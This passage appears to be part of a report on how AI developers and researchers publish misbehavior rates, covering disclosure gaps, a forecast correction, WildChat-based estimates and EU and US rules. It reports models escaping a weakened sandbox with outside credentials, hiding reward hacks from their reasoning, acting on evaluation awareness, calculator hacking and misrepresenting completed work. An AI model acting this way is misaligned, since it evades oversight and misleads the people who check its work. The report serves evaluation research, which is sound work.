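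The record lets readers find weaknesses that the headline rate doesn't show. For example, the human check found no missed cases in 400 unflagged runs, which is compatible with a true share of missed cases of up to about 0.75%. At that share, there would be about 30 missed cases among the 3,978 unflagged runs, and the misbehavior rate would be 1.2% instead of 0.45%. The evaluator could narrow this range by reading more unflagged runs.

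The exclusions are less worrying because these runs failed before the agent did anything, so the agent can't have caused the failures. Counting every excluded run as misbehavior would raise the rate to 3.3%.

### What current reports state

Some published rates come with far more of this information than others. The next table covers five, beginning with Astra's 0.063% rate of severe flags.

The second comes from a test of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an environment meant to isolate the model from other systems. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that the test had more than 1,800 scenarios, most of which the model could solve only by escaping. The model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios.

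The others are the share of reward hacks that a model left out of its reasoning (36.4%, from Google), the rate of attacks by Astra on outside targets (12.0%, from the UK AI Security Institute), and the rate of harassment by GPT-5.4 in real traffic (measured by Williams and colleagues). "Not found" means that the text of the account in the second column doesn't give the item. If that account is a news summary or a quotation, the full report may still give it.

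| Rate | Account | Both counts | Unit | Exclusions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, 0.063% | OpenAI's system card | Stated | Stated | Partly stated |
| Claude Mythos 5.2, 3.1% | Help Net Security's summary | Partly stated | Stated | Not found |
| Gemini 4 Argon report, 36.4% | The passage that Cheng quotes | Not found | Stated | Not found |
| AISI's test of Astra, 12.0% | Summary in OpenAI's system card | Stated | Stated | Not found |
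| GPT-5.4 harassment, 63.4 per 100,000 | Williams and colleagues' paper | Partly stated | Stated | Partly stated |

Readers can sometimes recover a missing count. If "more than 1,800" means fewer than 1,900, Mythos 5.2 went outside the sandbox in 55 to 59 scenarios. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 3.3% on the same test, so the two models differ by only a handful of scenarios, and their order could easily reverse in another run. The drop from the previous version, Mythos 5.1, which scored 21%, is far too large to be due to chance. For GPT-5.4, a rate of 63.4 per 100,000 across about 700,000 responses implies roughly 444 flags. Readers can't recover a count from Google's figure because it is a percentage of an unknown number of hacks.

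An exclusion is "partly stated" if a report describes it without giving its size. For example, the card doesn't give the number of tasks that OpenAI left out of the coding simulation.

The other three checks need technical details that news summaries and short quotations usually omit, so the next table covers only the other three rates.

| Item | Astra, coding simulation | Astra, AISI's test | GPT-5.4, harassment |
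|---|---|---|---|
| Transcripts | Partly stated | Partly stated | Not found |
| Judge model | Not found | Not found | Stated |
| Judge instructions | Partly stated | Not found | Partly stated |
| Cut-off | Stated | Not found | Not needed (yes or no) |
| Prompts | Partly stated | Partly stated | Not found |
| Settings | Not found | Not found | Not found |
| Model snapshot | Partly stated | Partly stated | Partly stated |
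| Agent software | Partly stated | Partly stated | Partly stated |
| How the prompts were drawn | Partly stated | Partly stated | Stated |

No column has enough information for an outsider to rejudge or resample. For the coding simulation, OpenAI summarizes four of Astra's flagged cases and defines severity 3, but it names neither the judge nor the reasoning effort that Astra used. In the same chapter, it does name GPT-5.4 Thinking as the judge that looked for reasoning about grading and GPT-5.6 Sol as the judge that tested whether simulated tool replies looked real.

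The AISI column reflects OpenAI's summary, not AISI's own fuller account. The summary doesn't specify whether an attack had to succeed to count.

All three accounts name the model but not its exact version. Names can be especially misleading for Anthropic's newest models. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model with different safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Help Net Security reports that when Fable's safeguards block a cybersecurity request, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers it. Repeating the sandbox test on Fable could therefore partly measure Opus 4.8.

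Outside evaluators can also receive a version of a model that is never released to the public. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by thezvi, quotes a statement that METR's early version was stronger at AI research than the released model. The record for a METR result on "Mythos 5.2" would therefore need to state which version METR tested.

Even a clearly stated cut-off can leave readers unsure what a percentage means. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) discusses Anthropic's finding that 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts scored 6 or higher for evaluation awareness. A judge scored each transcript from 1 to 10 after an investigator had examined the model's internal activity. Scores of 2 to 5 cover both weak evidence and cases where the model seemed aware of the test but didn't act on it. The 43% therefore covers only transcripts in which awareness seemed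 to influence a choice, and the share with any awareness could be much higher. cheema calls the disclosure incomplete and the wording confusing. Outsiders couldn't rejudge these transcripts from the text alone, because the scores depend on the model's internal activity.

### Recomputing a correction from published numbers

Good records also let readers check how much a mistake mattered. Williams and colleagues filed their forecasts for GPT-5.4 and their analysis plan in a public archive on March 6, 2026. On April 20 they updated the forecasts but kept the same behaviors, measurement window, scoring formula and statistical tests.

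Because of a copying mistake, the filing listed GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 responses instead of 267.7. The error made the no-change forecast look worse.

The paper gives enough information to recalculate each forecast's score. GPT-5.4's actual rate was 322.3 per 100,000, and the scoring formula gives the following results, where lower is better.

| Forecast for fabricated facts | Rate per 100,000 | Score |
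|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 127.2 | 0.02276 |
| No change, with the copying mistake | 74 | 0.02397 |
| No change, corrected | 267.7 | 0.02176 |

With the mistake, the simulation beats the no-change forecast by about 0.0012, but after the correction it loses by about 0.0010. The correction changes the difference by 0.0022 for one behavior, or by 0.00011 in the average over all 20.

The published averages changed by the same amount, 0.00011. The simulation was ahead by 0.000078 on average in April and behind by 0.000032 in the final version. The copying mistake therefore explains the entire change in this comparison, and readers can confirm that the researchers didn't adjust anything else that affected it.

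Registering the forecasts did not prevent the mistake, and outsiders could not have discovered it from the filing because the correct rate comes from private traffic. The team found it after seeing the outcomes, when researchers have a reason to look harder for errors that hurt their case than for errors that help it. Here the correction hurt their case. Without the published April results, a reader could not have known that the simulation had once appeared ahead.

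### What outsiders can do with public conversations

Outsiders can't draw prompts from ChatGPT's private traffic, so OpenAI tested whether they could use old public conversations from WildChat instead. WildChat contains one million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Its creators offered free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to people who agreed to the publication of their chats.

Williams and colleagues selected 100,000 of these conversations at random and had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each write a new final answer. They then compared the misbehavior rates with those in real traffic. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 when they used recent private conversations.

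WildChat is therefore accurate enough to separate common behaviors from rare ones, but often not accurate enough to compare two models. In 63.9% of comparisons, it correctly predicted which of two models would have the lower rate, while guessing would be right about half the time.

In the companion post *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) found that 95% of the WildChat estimates were within a factor of 11 of the real rate. WildChat prompts also reproduced GPT-5.1's calculator hacking at about the rate real users saw. The original WildChat answers could not have contained this behavior, because they were generated years earlier by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

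Some numbers in the post differ from those in the paper. For example, hiding the chain of thought from the judge raised the average error for deception and similar behavior from 3.6 to 4.0 in the post and from 2.5 to 3.1 in the paper. The post covers more models, according to a footnote, adding o3 and GPT-5 to the three the paper used for this comparison. The lists of behaviors also differ slightly, since the post includes biological risks but leaves out sexual content involving minors and evaluation awareness. In the post, hiding the reasoning had the largest effect on concealed uncertainty, where the error roughly tripled.

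WildChat did much worse on six behaviors that Sheahan and Carroll associate with agents, such as lying about tools and misrepresenting completed work. They write that the errors for these were about 37 times larger than for the rest. That figure can't be based on the same kind of average as the others. The post's eight forms of misalignment, which include these six, had an average error factor of 3.6, and an error factor can't be below 1, so the six can't average more than about 4.5. The 37 may instead compare the differences between predicted and real rates, which tend to be larger for common behaviors, but the post doesn't explain the calculation.

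About two thirds of the sampled conversations have no more than two user messages, and 3% consist only of a greeting. The sample contains little of the long, tool-based work in which an agent might misreport what it did.

An outsider would probably also get less accurate results on ordinary chat than OpenAI did. Sheahan and Carroll ran the models with the company's full safety systems, so that the WildChat answers came from the same setup as the real ones, but researchers who use the API may not get the same instructions and filters as ChatGPT users.

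The post includes a test closer to what outsiders can do. Sheahan and Carroll sent 10,000 WildChat prompts through APIs to 15 models from four companies. They asked GPT-5.4 Thinking to flag anything it considered misaligned, without giving it a fixed list. They compared the resulting ranking of models with one from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented high-stakes conversations. For the 11 models in both rankings, 53 of the 55 pairs were in the same order.

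This agreement is surprising, because few WildChat users ask for anything dangerous. A model's everyday behavior may reflect how it behaves when the stakes are high. Or Petri's overall score may depend heavily on ordinary failures such as invented facts, so that both tests measure general quality. Sheahan and Carroll don't know which explanation is right. If it is the second, we could infer little from a good WildChat ranking about the dangerous behavior Petri was designed to find.

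Some points in the chart of Petri results were unlabeled, so Sheahan and Carroll had to infer which models they represented from the models' release dates. They also worried that an OpenAI judge might favor OpenAI's models. Repeating the test with o3 as the judge reversed only 5 of 105 pairs, but o3 is also an OpenAI model, so this doesn't rule out a shared bias.

### Why developers withhold records

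Developers have four main reasons for not publishing everything a checker would need. Each has at least a partial remedy.

**User privacy.** Real conversations can identify people even after a program removes their names. Williams and colleagues published only aggregate rates from ChatGPT traffic. Some records may not exist at all, because OpenAI promises certain customers that it won't retain their data. It says this sometimes prevents it from explaining in detail why its monitoring stopped a conversation.

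Public datasets from consenting users help, especially if developers test them against private traffic, as OpenAI did with WildChat. A company could also run an outsider's judge on its own servers and release only the counts. The outsider could then test a different definition of misbehavior without seeing anyone's messages, but would have to trust the company to run the judge correctly.

Public prompts can end up in the training data of later models, which may then do well only because they have seen the test. OpenAI suspects this happened with ExploitBench, which tests whether models can exploit known security flaws. GPT-6 Sol scored 81.7% on it, but succeeded in at most 5.5% of cases on an internal version with flaws disclosed between June and August 2026. The newer flaws may also be harder and the scoring may differ, so leakage may not explain the whole gap.

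An evaluator can publish a random sample of the prompts and a hash of the full set, as in the invented record. The evaluator can also release the old prompts when a new set replaces them, which lets outsiders check past results, though not the latest ones.

A working jailbreak is useful to attackers as well as researchers. OpenAI's public account of the safeguards for GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna leaves out details from the internal version, including information that might help attackers. Developers can instead show such material to vetted outsiders. For Astra, four private testing organizations received feedback on which layer of the safeguards had blocked each request, and OpenAI asked them to submit their full attack transcripts so it could reproduce their findings.

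**Compute.** Few outsiders could repeat OpenAI's automated search for jailbreaks in Astra. OpenAI estimates that one part of the search used 200,000 GPU-hours, not counting the compute used by the models that carried out the attacks.

Smaller checks are affordable. Anthropic charges $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens for Fable 5.2. If each of 100,000 conversations has 1,000 input tokens and needs 1,000 output tokens, including reasoning, generating new answers would cost $4,800. Judging could cost more, since a judge at the same price that reads 2,000 tokens and writes 500 for each conversation would cost $3,600 per behavior, or $72,000 for 20 behaviors. An outsider could save most of this by judging several behaviors at once or by checking only the most important ones. If the transcripts were published, the outsider wouldn't have to pay for new answers.

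These reasons don't justify every omission. Naming the judge for the coding simulation, giving Astra's reasoning effort and stating how many tasks OpenAI excluded would take almost no work and wouldn't reveal user data, leak prompts or help attackers.

### What standards and laws ask for

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and document the results, along with the criteria, the metrics and the method for identifying limitations. The Act set August 2, 2026 as the date from which the European Commission could enforce these duties with fines.

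The Commission's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, describes one way to comply. Its signatories, which include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, send the EU's AI Office a safety report for each model the code covers. The report must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the office can request more.

Five samples show what a test looks like, but they aren't enough to check a small rate. At Astra's rate of 0.063%, five random tasks would have only about a 0.3% chance of including a severe flag. The AI Office would have to request the flagged cases separately. The public sees less than the office does, because the code lets companies publish summaries and remove sensitive security and commercial information.

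California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in effect since January 1, 2026, requires large developers to publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments when they release a new frontier model, and to describe how much outside evaluators were involved. Developers may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details, but they must describe and justify the redactions as far as they can and keep the unredacted information for five years. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) has a section on the scope of its redactions.

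Neither the California law nor the EU code specifically requires developers to publish both the numerator and denominator of a misbehavior rate. The California law covers catastrophic risks, so a developer could comply without publishing anything about how often its model fabricates facts.

New York's legislature went further in June 2025, when it passed a version of the RAISE Act that required developers to keep enough detail about their tests for third parties to replicate them. The governor signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments that brought it closer to California's law.

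Technical guidance is more specific than the laws, but it is voluntary. In January 2026 the US standards agency NIST published the draft *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*. It advises evaluators to report statistical uncertainty, share details of how they ran a test, and limit their claims to what the results support. Like the NAAIMES guidance, it is mainly about automated benchmarks, so it doesn't cover every problem that misbehavior tests raise.

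*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) provides the most detailed checklist, written for tests of whether models could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. The checklist includes the number of test items, an example item, the model version, the number of runs, and whether anyone compared an automated grader with human experts. Evaluators could use most of these items for misbehavior rates with little change, but they would need to add the severity cut-off, the exclusions and how they drew the prompts.
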